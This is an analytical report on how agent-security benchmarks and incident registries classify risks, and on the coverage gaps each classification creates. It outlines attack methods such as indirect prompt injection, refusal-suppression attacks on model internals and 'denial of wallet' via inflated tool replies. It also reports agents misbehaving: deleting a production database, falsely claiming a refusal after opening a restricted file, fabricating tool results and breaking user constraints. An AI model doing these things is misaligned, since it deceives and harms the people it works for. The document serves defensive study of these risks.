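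The last step is easy to skip, but it can change the result completely.

The second step needs a rule for how much testing is enough. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) compares its own attack suite with 25 OWASP threat categories. It counts a category as represented if the suite has at least one attack of that kind, so a category with one attack counts the same as a category with a hundred. Eleven categories pass and three more pass in part, so coverage is 44%, or 56% with the partial passes included. The paper states that this shows presence, not exhaustive coverage.

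### Four targets and six techniques

In May 2026, Iyer and colleagues audited benchmarks using attacks they had extracted from 932 security papers. They sorted 507 types of attack by target and technique. The target is what the attacker wants: harmful text from the model (safety bypass), control over its actions (hijacking), private information, or a service that becomes slow, costly or unreliable.

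Attack techniques differ in which defence they get past. Instructional attacks override the rules about whose instructions come first. Persuasion targets the model's safety training, and obfuscation hides a request from input filters. Cross-modal attacks use images, audio or video to avoid safety measures designed for text. Indirect injection exploits the model's failure to distinguish outside material from its user's instructions. Attacks on model internals interfere with how the model produces text.

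The team then placed three benchmarks in this matrix. HarmBench tests whether language models comply with harmful requests, using 510 harmful behaviours and 18 attack methods. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test agents against planted instructions. Each number in the table is a count of attack types, and the letters show which cells HarmBench (H), InjecAgent (I) and AgentDojo (A) test.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals | Total |
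|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | 78 (H, partly) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H, partly) | 0 | 13 | 377 |
| Hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 | 68 |
| Information theft | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 | 35 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 27 |

InjecAgent and AgentDojo test exactly the same two cells, although Iyer and colleagues write that the three benchmarks have no overlapping cells. Only HarmBench shares no cells with the others. Dropping either InjecAgent or AgentDojo would therefore not reduce coverage on this matrix. Finer categories would separate the two. For example, Kuang and colleagues credit InjecAgent, but not AgentDojo, with tests in which an agent destroys part of a system.

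Adding benchmarks doesn't necessarily add coverage. Iyer and colleagues also mapped AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, and all three test only cells that HarmBench already tests.

### How the same audit gives 25% and 80%

The three benchmarks test 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%. The tested cells contain 78 + 108 + 125 + 53 + 45 + 0 = 409 of the 507 attack types, or 81%, which Iyer and colleagues round to about 80%. Both percentages are correct, but they differ because the first counts each cell equally and the second counts each attack type equally.

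The table also shows two other weightings calculated from the same matrix. The third row is the average, across the four targets, of the share of each target's attack types that lie in tested cells (97%, 66%, 0% and 0%).

| What counts equally | All tested cells | Leaving out cells tested only partly |
|---|---|---|
| The 24 cells | 25% | 17% |
| The 19 cells that contain an attack type | 26% | 16% |
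| The four targets | 41% | 32% |
| The 507 attack types | 81% | 55% |

Counting cells equally treats every combination as equally important. Disrupting a service by obfuscation, which has one known attack type, gets the same weight as bypassing safety training by obfuscation, which has 125. Cells in which the team found no attacks also get full weight.

Counting every attack type equally makes a cell's importance proportional to the number of types listed in it. Iyer and colleagues reject this because it confuses research attention with danger. Service disruption may have few types because few people have studied it, and another jailbreak test doesn't help a company facing such an attack. They point to published attacks that made models use up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens, or cut a service to 1% of its capacity with five requests a minute. These results show that the attacks can work,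 but not how often people use them.

The 81% also depends on a more doubtful assumption, that a benchmark which tests a cell tests everything in it. HarmBench has 18 attack methods, while its four cells contain 364 attack types. Even if every method matched a different type, HarmBench would test only about 5% of them. So "80% of attack types" counts every type that shares a cell with a tested one, whether or not anyone has tested that type itself.

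The 25% coverage figure depends more on how the rows and columns are divided than Iyer and colleagues suggest. Splitting a column can raise it, although they argue that splitting rows or columns can only lower it. If someone split indirect injection into two columns and the agent benchmarks tested both, coverage would rise to 8 of 28 cells, or 29%. Merging all the techniques into one column would raise it to three of four targets, or 75%. The service disruption row stays empty under all these changes, and the model internals column stays empty unless someone merges it with another, so these gaps are better evidence than the percentage.

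How much attacks on model internals matter depends on the user. Iyer and colleagues cite an attack that suppresses the words a model would use to refuse. It succeeded 96% of the time on requests where GCG, an automated search for jailbreak text, succeeded 69% of the time. But many of these attacks require access to the model's weights or word probabilities. A company that rents a model through an ordinary interface may reasonably give them little weight, but one that runs its own copy should not.

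### The cell with 544 tests and no attack types

The cell for information theft by indirect injection contains none of the 507 attack types, even though both agent benchmarks test this risk. InjecAgent alone has 544 data-stealing cases (32 attacker goals combined with 17 user tasks), more than half of its 1,054 total.

In an appendix, Iyer and colleagues call the empty cell a "corpus gap", meaning that such attacks are possible but absent from the papers they collected. Their example is a poisoned document that tells a model to reveal its hidden instructions. This explanation is hard to accept, because InjecAgent, published in 2024, contains hundreds of such cases, and EchoLeak is a clear real-world example.

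The sorting rules are a better explanation. Iyer and colleagues assign an attack to safety bypass if it succeeds when the model writes something, and to hijacking if it succeeds when the model does something. An agent usually has to call a tool to steal data, so someone applying this rule would tend to label the theft as hijacking. Of the 49 indirect injection types, 45 are in the hijacking row. For the agent benchmarks, however, the team chose the row by the attacker's goal, so data theft went under information theft.

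The team's reliability test supports this reading. Two experts independently labelled 115 attacks and chose the same cell 86% of the time, but they disagreed on 6 of the 15 information disclosure attacks. One disputed attack extracts documents from an agent's retrieval database and could count as either hijacking or information theft. The team placed the benchmarks by reading their documentation and reported no similar test for them.

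If the hijacking rule applied to the benchmarks too, coverage would fall to 5 of 24 cells, or 21%, while the share of attack types would stay at 81%. An auditor can avoid this inconsistency by using one written rule for both the attacks and the benchmarks.

### What the rows leave out

The four targets come from STRIDE. Iyer and colleagues match safety bypass to tampering, hijacking to elevation of privilege, information theft to information disclosure, and service disruption to denial of service. They drop spoofing and repudiation as irrelevant to the attacks they study.

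The rows are therefore security properties, not harms to people. Someone could fill all 24 cells without testing whether an agent discriminates against job applicants.

The audit also omits failures with no adversary. Iyer and colleagues used a language model to read the papers, and their prompt told it to ignore failures that nobody triggered deliberately, such as "hallucination risk" and "premature actions". The Replit deletion therefore has no cell, and the lack of tests for such failures can't appear as a gap in the audit.

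### Forty agent benchmarks in ten categories

Li and colleagues, whose survey included the ranking of twelve models on four benchmarks, used a broader list. They recorded which of ten risks each of 40 agent safety benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026 tests.

The ten categories mix mechanisms (indirect prompt injection), components (memory) and consequences (loss of privacy). Li and colleagues combined them from earlier surveys. One of those surveys, *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), warns that its own categories are not mutually exclusive. A benchmark can also have more than one main target, so the counts below add up to 49.

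| Risk | Benchmarks with it as a main target |
|---|---|
| Multi-agent risks | 9 |
| Memory and state | 7 |
| Autonomy and control | 6 |
| Privacy and data | 6 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 5 |
| Tool misuse | 5 |
| Direct misuse by the user | 4 |
| Goal misalignment | 4 |
| Environment and ecosystem | 3 |
| Robustness and reliability | 0 |

One author assigned the labels, and three language models then checked them for mistakes. The models suggested no change to 99.1% of the entries, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that this figure probably overstates reliability, because the models were reviewing existing labels and may have anchored on them.

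The survey also records where the pressure to misbehave comes from. It comes from material in the agent's environment in 13 benchmarks, from other agents in nine, from the task or its incentives in eight, and from the user in four. Only six benchmarks test the agent's own tendencies, such as scheming or resisting shutdown.

Li and colleagues conclude that benchmarks concentrate too much on outside pressure. This seems right, but "only six" slightly understates how many benchmarks need no attacker. The eight based on tasks and incentives don't need one either, so the total is 14 of 40, including ODCV-Bench.

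### Nine benchmarks with one design

On these counts, multi-agent risk looks like the best-tested category. However, all nine benchmarks run their agents in a sandbox with a fixed set of tools, and none tests cascading failures, which OWASP lists as a separate category. Six measure only safety, so an agent that refused every task could score well on them.

When all the tests in a category share a design, they can all miss the same failure. Agents restricted to a short list of approved tools could hardly have done what OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face case, so another benchmark with that restriction would probably miss it too. One benchmark that let agents run arbitrary code might add more coverage than several more with fixed tools.

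The seven memory benchmarks have a similar problem. Six of the seven are devoted to memory, and all six test whether an attacker can plant something harmful in what the agent stores or retrieves. None of the six tests whether an agent forgets a safety rule during ordinary use. All three environment benchmarks concern physical dangers in simulated households, although Li and colleagues' definition of the category also includes malicious plugins and unauthorized financial transactions.

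Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 use sandboxes. Li and colleagues count only one, WASP, that tests agents on live systems. But WASP runs on copies of GitLab and Reddit, so the correct number may be zero.

If benchmarks share a design choice, even a small one can shift all their results in the same direction. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) renamed tools in existing benchmarks while keeping the attacks and scoring rules fixed. Agent Security Bench gives its malicious tools revealing names such as "DNSPoisoning". With neutral names such as "DNSConfiguration", the attack success rate rose by 11.67 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 13.21 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. If every benchmark in a category used revealing names, agents would look safer than they are, and adding more such benchmarks would not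 correct the error.

A tool name's alarming meaning explains only part of its effect on attacks. On MCPTox, a benchmark that hides instructions in tool descriptions, a revealing name lowered the attack success rate for GPT-5-mini by 11.00 points, but a harmless name of the same length and format lowered it by 8.54 points. On AgentDojo, renaming a tool changed the rate for GPT-4o-mini by only half a point. An auditor therefore has to test whether a shared feature matters.

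Counting the different designs in each category, as well as the benchmarks, would give a better measure of coverage. Li and colleagues provide most of the data needed, because they labelled every benchmark by its source of pressure, realism, tools, scoring method, level of judgement, and treatment of usefulness.

### Four audits and their gaps

Other researchers have done similar audits with other categories, and the main gap was different in each audit. Kuang and colleagues used the nine entry points and five effects in their EvoRiskBench to compare it with eight other benchmarks. Chen and colleagues checked ten benchmarks against eight measures that they think a company running agents would need, such as how quickly a system recovers after a compromise and whether a change of plan triggers a new request for permission.

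| Audit | Categories | Benchmarks | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iyer and colleagues | 4 targets by 6 techniques | 6 | Service disruption, model internals |
| Li and colleagues | 10 risks | 40 | Robustness |
| Kuang and colleagues | 9 entry points, 5 effects | 9 | Messages between agents, delegation to subagents |
| Chen and colleagues | 8 measures of an agent platform | 10 | Six measures, including recovery and use of tools beyond their permitted scope |

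The choice of benchmarks explains some of the disagreement. Kuang and colleagues found that only their own benchmark, EvoRiskBench, fully tests messages between agents. But their table includes none of the nine benchmarks on multi-agent risks that Li and colleagues list. EvoRiskBench is also the only benchmark in the table with full marks in every column, which is to be expected because its designers chose the columns.

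The categories explain much of the remaining difference between the two papers' findings. Li and colleagues have no category for service disruption, so they could not have found that gap. If a test had an attacker plant text that made an agent spend its owner's budget, Li and colleagues would presumably file it under prompt injection. Iyer and colleagues could not have found the robustness gap, because most robustness failures have no attacker.

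The service disruption gap was also smaller than it looked. Iyer and colleagues cite BenchOverflow, which measures how ordinary prompts can make models produce excessive text, as evidence on service disruption attacks, but it isn't one of the six benchmarks they audited. SafeRAG, which Li and colleagues include in their survey, covers denial of service as one of its four attack types. Kuang and colleagues rate AgentHazard and AgentCanary as fully testing resource exhaustion and Agent Security Bench as partially testing it. It would be more accurate to say that the best-known benchmarks ignored service disruption than that nobody had a standard test for it.

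The robustness gap depends even more on definitions. Li and colleagues include only benchmarks that explicitly measure safety, security or alignment, so a test of whether typing errors stop an agent from finishing its work would not qualify. They count robustness as a main target only when it is an explicit objective, and list seven benchmarks that touch on it. One of these, ST-WebAgentBench, includes robustness among its six policy dimensions.

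The poor robustness category also overlaps with tool misuse. Li and colleagues put wrong tool arguments caused by hallucination under tool misuse, but list made-up tool arguments as an example of poor robustness. If they had counted ToolEmu's tests of faulty tool use under both, the count for poor robustness might have been one instead of zero. Still, they are probably right that few benchmarks before March 2026 repeated a safety test with small changes to see whether the result held.

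Some failures fall outside both audits. *StressWeb* (2026) changes web pages in ways that shouldn't stop a competent agent. Under some of these changes, more than 96% of runs contained repeated identical actions, compared with 58.4% on the original pages, and one agent repeated the same action 92 times. If the action costs money, repeating it could exhaust a budget, as an attack could. Iyer and colleagues would exclude this failure because there is no attacker, and Li and colleagues would probably exclude it because the benchmark measures performance.

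No choice of categories can reveal a risk that nobody has listed. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 AI safety benchmarks and finds that 81% test only known risks defined in advance. Such benchmarks could get a full coverage score in an audit that uses the same known risks as its categories.

### Newer tests of service disruption

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, September 2026) introduced DoW-Bench, which tests "denial of wallet", an attack that runs up the victim's bill. An attacker who controls the replies of an approved tool returns long, plausible text along with a reason to call the tool again. The agent keeps each reply in its context, so the model provider charges for processing that text again on every later model call.

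The cost grows quickly. If the first prompt has P tokens and each reply adds T, then N calls process

N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

input tokens in total. With P and T both at 1,000, ten calls process 55,000 tokens and a hundred calls process 5.05 million, so ten times as many calls cost about 92 times as much. In the most extreme session, the total input was 14,293 times the size of the first call. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40, while no normal session cost more than $0.025.

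DoW-Bench records tokens and prices, which Iyer and colleagues had listed among the measurements missing from all six benchmarks they audited. EvoRiskBench, the other main addition, has 90 resource exhaustion tasks. In both, the harmful text reaches the agent through outside material, so both would fill the same cell of Iyer and colleagues' matrix, service disruption by indirect injection. The share of cells covered would rise from 25% to 29%, but the share of attack types covered would rise only from 80.7% to 81.5%, because that cell has only four types. The service disruption row would no longer be empty, but five of its six cells would still lack a test from any of these benchmarks.

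### Newer tests of robustness

More researchers have worked on robustness, and several of their tests are close to what Li and colleagues asked for. *AgentBoundary* (2026) turns a task into four versions, varying how dangerous it looks and whether the agent has permission. A good agent should change its behaviour only when the permission changes. Comparing the four versions distinguishes sound judgement from a habit of refusing anything that sounds risky, which a single version can't do.

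*Same Intent, Different Actions* (2026) varies how the user frames a request while keeping its purpose fixed. In one run, the small model Qwen3-8B told the user it couldn't do the task, but the record showed that it had already opened a restricted file without approval. A test that checked only the final answer would have counted this as a safe refusal.

Wording also matters for models without tools. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) finds that tests with one standard wording miss new unsafe compliance at rates of 5–13%. Anyone who rewords prompts for a test needs to check that the meaning stays the same. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), which tests tool use under typing errors and paraphrases, had a language model check a sample of its changes for this reason.

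An agent may also behave differently each time it runs the same test. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) criticizes security benchmarks for usually reporting a single run or an average, when the worst run may matter most. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) repeats each test k times and counts a failure if any run ends in an unsafe action. If an agent fails 5% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in ten runs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The paper reports that every model's failures rose with more runs. Adding runs cannot lower this measure, so a buyer should look at the size of the rise.

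*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Because an agent that fails every time gets a perfect score, this measure is useful only alongside others. The paper scores safety separately, with a heavier penalty for more serious violations.

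Faulty tools are another source of risk. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) introduces timeouts, changed formats and authorization errors, then measures whether the agent recovers. This partly addresses the recovery gap that Chen and colleagues found, although they were concerned with recovery after an attack. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents sometimes invent a result even after receiving an error message. If a tool returns only part of its output without an error message, the agent doesn't get that warning.

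The memory benchmarks don't test whether agents forget safety rules, but two papers address this risk. When an agent's context fills up, the agent replaces the conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examines real coding-agent sessions and finds that summaries drop rules about how to work, or what not to do, six times more often than they drop descriptions of what to build. The agent can reread its files, but it can't recover a dropped rule that appeared only in the conversation.

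*Governance Decay* (2026) tests whether an agent's final tool call breaks a rule from earlier in the conversation, for example by emailing someone outside an allowed domain or deleting data from a live database. The database example closely resembles what happened at Replit, although nobody has shown that Replit's agent lost its instructions through compaction.

These tests can also conflict with the ones for service disruption. Zhang and colleagues found that compressing old tool replies cut costs and still let agents complete 10 or 11 of 12 tasks that needed earlier information, compared with two when the replies were deleted. They compressed the replies by fixed rules, which is probably safer than having a model summarize the whole conversation. But a company that tested only for cost could easily choose a form of compression that also removed its safety rules.

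On Li and colleagues' list, most of this work would count as robustness and the compaction tests as memory. Robustness might be more useful as a second axis than as a tenth category. Karamchandani and colleagues tested it by rerunning existing benchmarks with different tool names. For each of the other nine risks, an auditor could record whether anyone has repeated the tests with new wording, a faulty tool or a shortened memory.

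## Checking the categories against recorded incidents

It is fairer to test a classification on events that played no part in its design than on the cases it was built from. Designers usually use those cases, but this proves little because they will have adjusted the categories until the cases fitted. In the fairer test, the tester fixes the categories first, collects events without searching by category, and then records how many events fit no category, how many fit several, and which categories stay empty.

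In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted what went wrong between people and agents in 695 incidents into 12 failure modes, such as "insufficient control" and "no effective repair". The incidents came from two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. As a small test of the categories, they then drew 280 records at random from the 2,775 that their search had not picked out. Of these, 23 were relevant, and all 23 fitted an existing mode.

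That is encouraging, but 23 is a small sample. Even if 12% of such incidents needed a new category, about one sample in twenty of that size would contain none of them. The people judging the fit had also written the categories, and they could give an incident several modes, which made it easier to find one that fit. The sample is more useful for estimating what the search missed. If 8.2% of the unused records were relevant, that would be about 228 incidents, or a quarter of the total.

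### How the Agent Incident Registry collects and codes events

The Agent Incident Registry, which includes both EchoLeak and the Replit deletion, allows a larger test. The version that Kumar and colleagues froze on September 5, 2026 has 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, researchers' write-ups and court records. According to the registry's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the team gathers leads by source and never by type of attack. This matters for testing categories because a search for "prompt injection" would mostly find prompt injections.

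The search produced 602 candidates, and merging duplicates removed 115. Every record needs a source that the team retrieved and a word-for-word quotation that supports the record. The team set aside another 52 leads that lacked such a source. The quotation shows that somebody made the claim, but not that the claim is true.

Each record then gets several separate labels, including how the event became public, the agent's role (it acted, was itself the target, or produced something that a person acted on), and whether harm actually occurred. One curator assigned the initial labels, and a second person who could see those labels checked all 487 records. Kumar and colleagues therefore give no figure for agreement between coders, and nobody knows how often someone labeling the records independently would choose differently.

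### Realized harm and demonstrated attacks

The registry separates realized harm from demonstrated attacks because they become public in different ways. The table shows this split for all records and for the 336 in which a generative AI system acted.

| How the event became public | All records | With realized harm | Generative agent acted | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
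| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 336 | 81 |

Disclosures and demonstrations make up 285 of the records but include only five cases of realized harm. In one of the five, a demonstration ran attacker-controlled code on the machines of 16 people who had not consented. Overall, 38% of the records involve realized harm, but this share depends heavily on how much researchers publish. Twice as many disclosures and demonstrations with the same results would have lowered it to about 24% without making anyone safer.

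Of the 92 failures that involved no adversary, 87 caused harm, but we can't infer from this that an agent's mistakes nearly always hurt someone, because owners have little reason to tell the public when an agent almost deletes a database. Security researchers, by contrast, have good reason to publish an attack even if it hurt nobody.

Kumar and colleagues also count failures of physical autonomous systems. Subtracting one of their groups from another shows that 44 of the 92 failures involved machines without generative AI. These machines account for 43 of the 87 harmful cases.

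The columns for generative agents, which exclude those machines, come from an appendix that divides the 336 records by how independently the agent acted. The appendix lists 4 no-adversary failures with realized harm for assistants, 1 for agents that need approval, 16 for semi-autonomous agents and 13 for fully autonomous ones. These 34 cases are 42% of the 81 harmful cases.

Failures with no adversary make up only 11% of the 336 records. Counting every record therefore makes them look like a minor problem, while counting harm puts them close to attacks in the wild, which account for 54%. A list that contains only attacks leaves out those 34 cases.

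Companies may hide accidents and attacks to different degrees, so the 42% is not an estimate of how often agents fail without an attacker. Removing the registry's largest source, an independent research site that supplied 75 of the 336 records, leaves the 42% unchanged because none of those records involved realized harm.

The appendix also shows how easily a raw comparison between types of agent could mislead. Realized harm appears in 8% of the records for assistants and 54% of those for fully autonomous agents, but 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue so that every level of autonomy had the same mix of disclosure routes, the shares with realized harm were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents. Some of the groups behind this adjustment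 contain only one or two records, so it doesn't show that autonomy is harmless, but it does show that the raw comparison can't be used as evidence that autonomy causes harm.

### How the OWASP list fares

Kumar and colleagues applied OWASP's ten categories to the whole registry. They judged 36 records outside the list's scope, mostly failures of perception or planning in machines without generative AI. They gave the other 451 records 964 labels, an average of 2.14 each, and 350 of those records (78%) had more than one label.

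Every record within scope got at least one label from the OWASP list, but this is weak evidence that the list is complete. Fixed rules supplied all the labels for 175 of the records, and "rogue agents" is broad enough to cover most harmful behaviour outside an agent's authority. The list also has no "other" category, so coders have a reason to stretch the existing ones. Coverage is easier to judge for Kumar and colleagues' own list of eight ways an event can start, which has an "other" category that holds 113 of the 487 records.

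The test is also not fully independent, because OWASP used EchoLeak and Replit as examples when it launched the list. A more independent test would use only incidents that became public after December 2025, when OWASP had finished the categories.

The average of 2.14 labels per incident partly reflects the overlap between OWASP's categories, but some incidents also involve several distinct failures, which should each have their own label. The average doesn't show how much each of these contributes, but the pairs of labels might. If two categories nearly always appear together, one of them is probably redundant, whereas categories that appear in many different combinations are probably recording different things.

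Forcing each incident into one category can hide much more than overlapping categories do. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) sorted 62 agent incidents into four layers: the single agent, groups of agents, the people supervising them, and the engineering operations that run them. They had expected a substantial share to belong mainly to groups or supervision, but 84% went to the single agent. This is largely because they assigned each incident to the first layer that could have stopped it, and the single agent comes first.

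Counting every layer involved in each incident raised supervision from 3% of incidents to 69%, and engineering operations from 2% to 79%. A manager who saw only the lower figures might reasonably cut the budget for human oversight.

The exact percentages are uncertain because language models did the initial coding and one author settled disagreements. Two differently worded prompts to the same model had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.83, but agreement with another company's model was only 0.64.

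### What attack tests and earlier research leave out

Kumar and colleagues also used the registry to check InjecAgent, the benchmark of planted instructions. The registry has 12 "surfaces", or kinds of system, such as coding agents, browser agents, memory stores and multi-agent systems. InjecAgent's 1,054 cases fall under three of them, with 434 for enterprise assistants, 434 for browser agents and 186 for coding agents. All 1,054 involve an attacker, so none resembles the registry's 92 failures that involved no attacker.

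Taken literally, InjecAgent covers one surface rather than three, because it runs every case in the same generic test program. The count of three depends on Kumar and colleagues' matching of its tools to the kinds of agent that would use them. The cases also vary less than one would expect from their number. The 434 browser cases, for example, combine seven user tools with the same 62 attacks.

InjecAgent's designers set out to test one kind of attack, so it would be unfair to criticize them for this gap. But the gap matters to a company that treats a good InjecAgent score as evidence that its agent is safe in general. To cover failures that involve no attacker, Kumar and colleagues suggest changing the agent's workload, its permissions, the system's state and the means of recovery, without adding any text from an attacker.

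Research on coding agents has a similar gap. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 problem reports in the GitHub repositories of 13 coding tools and models, and confirmed 547 safety failures during ordinary use. They compared these with 185 research papers on the safety of AI-written code. The table shows some of the 33 risks they identified. A report or paper can count towards more than one risk.

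| Risk | User reports | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit constraint or instruction | 221 | 2 |
| Destructive operations | 134 | 0 |
| Getting around access controls | 100 | 0 |
| Claiming to have done work without evidence | 86 | 0 |
| Leaking secrets | 44 | 13 |
| Inventing software packages | 1 | 6 |

The Replit deletion would fit the first two rows, which together have two papers. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Al Hasan and Biswas developed some of the categories from the user reports. The papers also go back to 2020, before developers commonly let models run commands. Users are also more likely to complain about lost files than about an invented package, which may just fail to install. Still, it is hard to explain 134 reports and no papers by these biases alone.

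Three of the risks, including the use of outdated or vulnerable packages, appear in papers but in none of the 547 reports. A developer might not notice a vulnerable package for years, so the lack of reports is a poor reason to remove that category.

### Two studies of wider AI incidents

Other researchers have tested categories on AI incidents in general, most of which don't involve agents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers 499 generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Two people coded each incident for up to two harms, up to two affected parties, and every contributing failure mode. They compared codes periodically and settled all disagreements by discussion.

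The study started from existing lists, so it also tests them. The harm lists fit the incidents well. The team reorganized privacy harms but had to add only one new kind of harm, "overburdening ecosystems", for cases such as magazines that closed their online submissions after a flood of AI-written stories. The list of failure modes fit less well because it had been limited to engineering failures. The team added modes for the ways people use a system, and 301 of the 499 incidents (60%) had at least one of these. Malicious use appeared in 198 incidents, compared with 56 for hallucination.

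Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subject of a deepfake. Velázquez and colleagues had found the opposite in 639 AI incidents of all kinds. Li and colleagues plausibly attribute the contrast to differences between generative and older AI. But Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify their incidents, so the difference in method may also have contributed.

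The mapping also gives some evidence on whether causes and harms are independent in real cases, which ATBench's synthetic runs could not show. Malicious use was the most common failure mode behind four categories of harm: loss of autonomy, political and economic harm, psychological harm, and financial and business harm. An analyst who knows only that someone used a system maliciously therefore can't tell what harm followed. Other combinations covered a much narrower range of incidents. When hallucination led to a human rights or civil liberties harm, all but one of the cases involved false information in court.

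These counts are not comparable with the registry's counts of realized harm, because Li and colleagues coded the worst case they could imagine when a report didn't make clear whether harm had occurred. Many of the incidents also involved deepfakes, so we can learn little from the mapping about how agents fail. For work on agents, the mapping is more useful as evidence that a list limited to engineering failures can miss a cause present in most of the incidents.

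The second study compares the risks that different groups worry about with those reported in the news. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 model cards (documents in which developers describe their models) from Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and most of those sections contained only the blank template. After removing duplicates, the team had 2,863 risks.

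The comparison covers all 37,401 mentions of risks in the developers' cards, 967 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. A language model sorted the incidents and the risks from the cards into the repository's seven domains. The table shows the share of each source's entries in five of those domains.

| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
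|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about the other two domains. Discrimination and toxicity made up 44% of their mentions, compared with 27% of the incidents, and system safety and failures made up 37% of their mentions, compared with 24% of the incidents.

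Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both overlook malicious use and misinformation. On malicious use, the evidence is much stronger for developers, who are 18 percentage points below the incidents, than for researchers, who are only five points below. Classifier errors could account for some of the researchers' gap. The classifier matched the repository's human labels 83% of the time, and most of its errors involved malicious use, misinformation or system safety.

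Another weakness of the developers' percentages is that they count mentions copied from one model card to another, and 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates. A widely copied warning therefore counts many times, although most of the people who copied it may never have thought about the risk.

### Which events reach a database

All these studies use public reports, which are not a sample of deployed systems. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters an event must pass to enter a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize that AI was involved, keep a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fall within its scope.

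Differences at each filter compound. Suppose two kinds of harm are equally common, but one has a 90% chance of passing each of six filters and the other has a 50% chance. About 53% of the first kind would reach the database, compared with 1.6% of the second, so the first would look 34 times as common.

Sudden, visible harm passes these filters more easily than the slow harm that the MIT tracker also misses. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, lists growing dependence on a chatbot and subtle persuasion among the harms that databases probably under-count. Incident databases also over-represent large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). Kumar and colleagues searched only in English.

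Checking categories against recorded incidents can show that a category is missing, but not that one is unnecessary. The share of socioeconomic and environmental risks is over four times as large in researchers' lists as in the incident database. Researchers may worry too much about these risks, or the database may be unable to record them, and we can't tell which from this comparison.

The registry's authors also have a commercial interest. All five work for Anaconda, which announced on August 4, 2026 that it had bought Enkrypt AI, a seller of AI security products (Anaconda, 2026). A company that sells protection for agents benefits if agent failures look numerous and varied. Kumar and colleagues disclose the conflict, and outsiders can check individual cases using the source and quotation in each record. But outsiders can't check which events the team failed to find, and a planned correction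 process, independent of Anaconda, was not yet running when the team froze the data.

Missing details limit the registry further. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't describe how any safeguard performed, and none of the records establishes what level of tool access the agent had. This is a general problem with public reports, which leave out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning and browser history, as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. Wang and colleagues add that neither of the databases they used records whether a human checkpoint existed or whether anyone could undo the result. An analyst can often tell from such records what kind of failure occurred, but seldom which control would have prevented it.

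## Setting priorities for safeguards

A company that runs agents has to choose safeguards before anyone knows exactly how the agents will fail, and how it groups the risks can determine which safeguards it adopts first.

### Five risks at an invented company

The company and figures in this example are invented. The company's agent handles customer records and pays suppliers, and it faces five risks over the next year. The expected yearly loss from each risk is its chance of occurring multiplied by the loss it would cause.

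| Mechanism | Consequence | Chance per year | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Data leak | 10% | $1m | $100,000 |
| Prompt injection | Wrong payment | 5% | $1m | $50,000 |
| Agent error | Database deletion | 8% | $2m | $160,000 |
| Agent error | Data leak | 10% | $0.5m | $50,000 |
| Malicious plugin | Data leak | 6% | $1.5m | $90,000 |

The total is $450,000. Three managers who add up the same rows under different headings get three different first priorities.

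| Type of list | First priority | Second | Third | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By mechanism | Agent error, $210,000 | Injection, $150,000 | Malicious plugin, $90,000 | Nothing |
| By consequence | Data leaks, $240,000 | Deletion, $160,000 | Wrong payment, $50,000 | Nothing |
| Attacks only | Injection, $150,000 | Malicious plugin, $90,000 | | $210,000 (47%) |

The manager with the list of attacks is worst off, because 47% of the expected loss doesn't appear on it. The other two have complete lists, but their rankings depend on how finely someone divided the categories. If the second manager split data leaks equally into leaks of customer data and leaks of supplier data, each would come to $120,000, and database deletion would move into first place even though no risk had changed.

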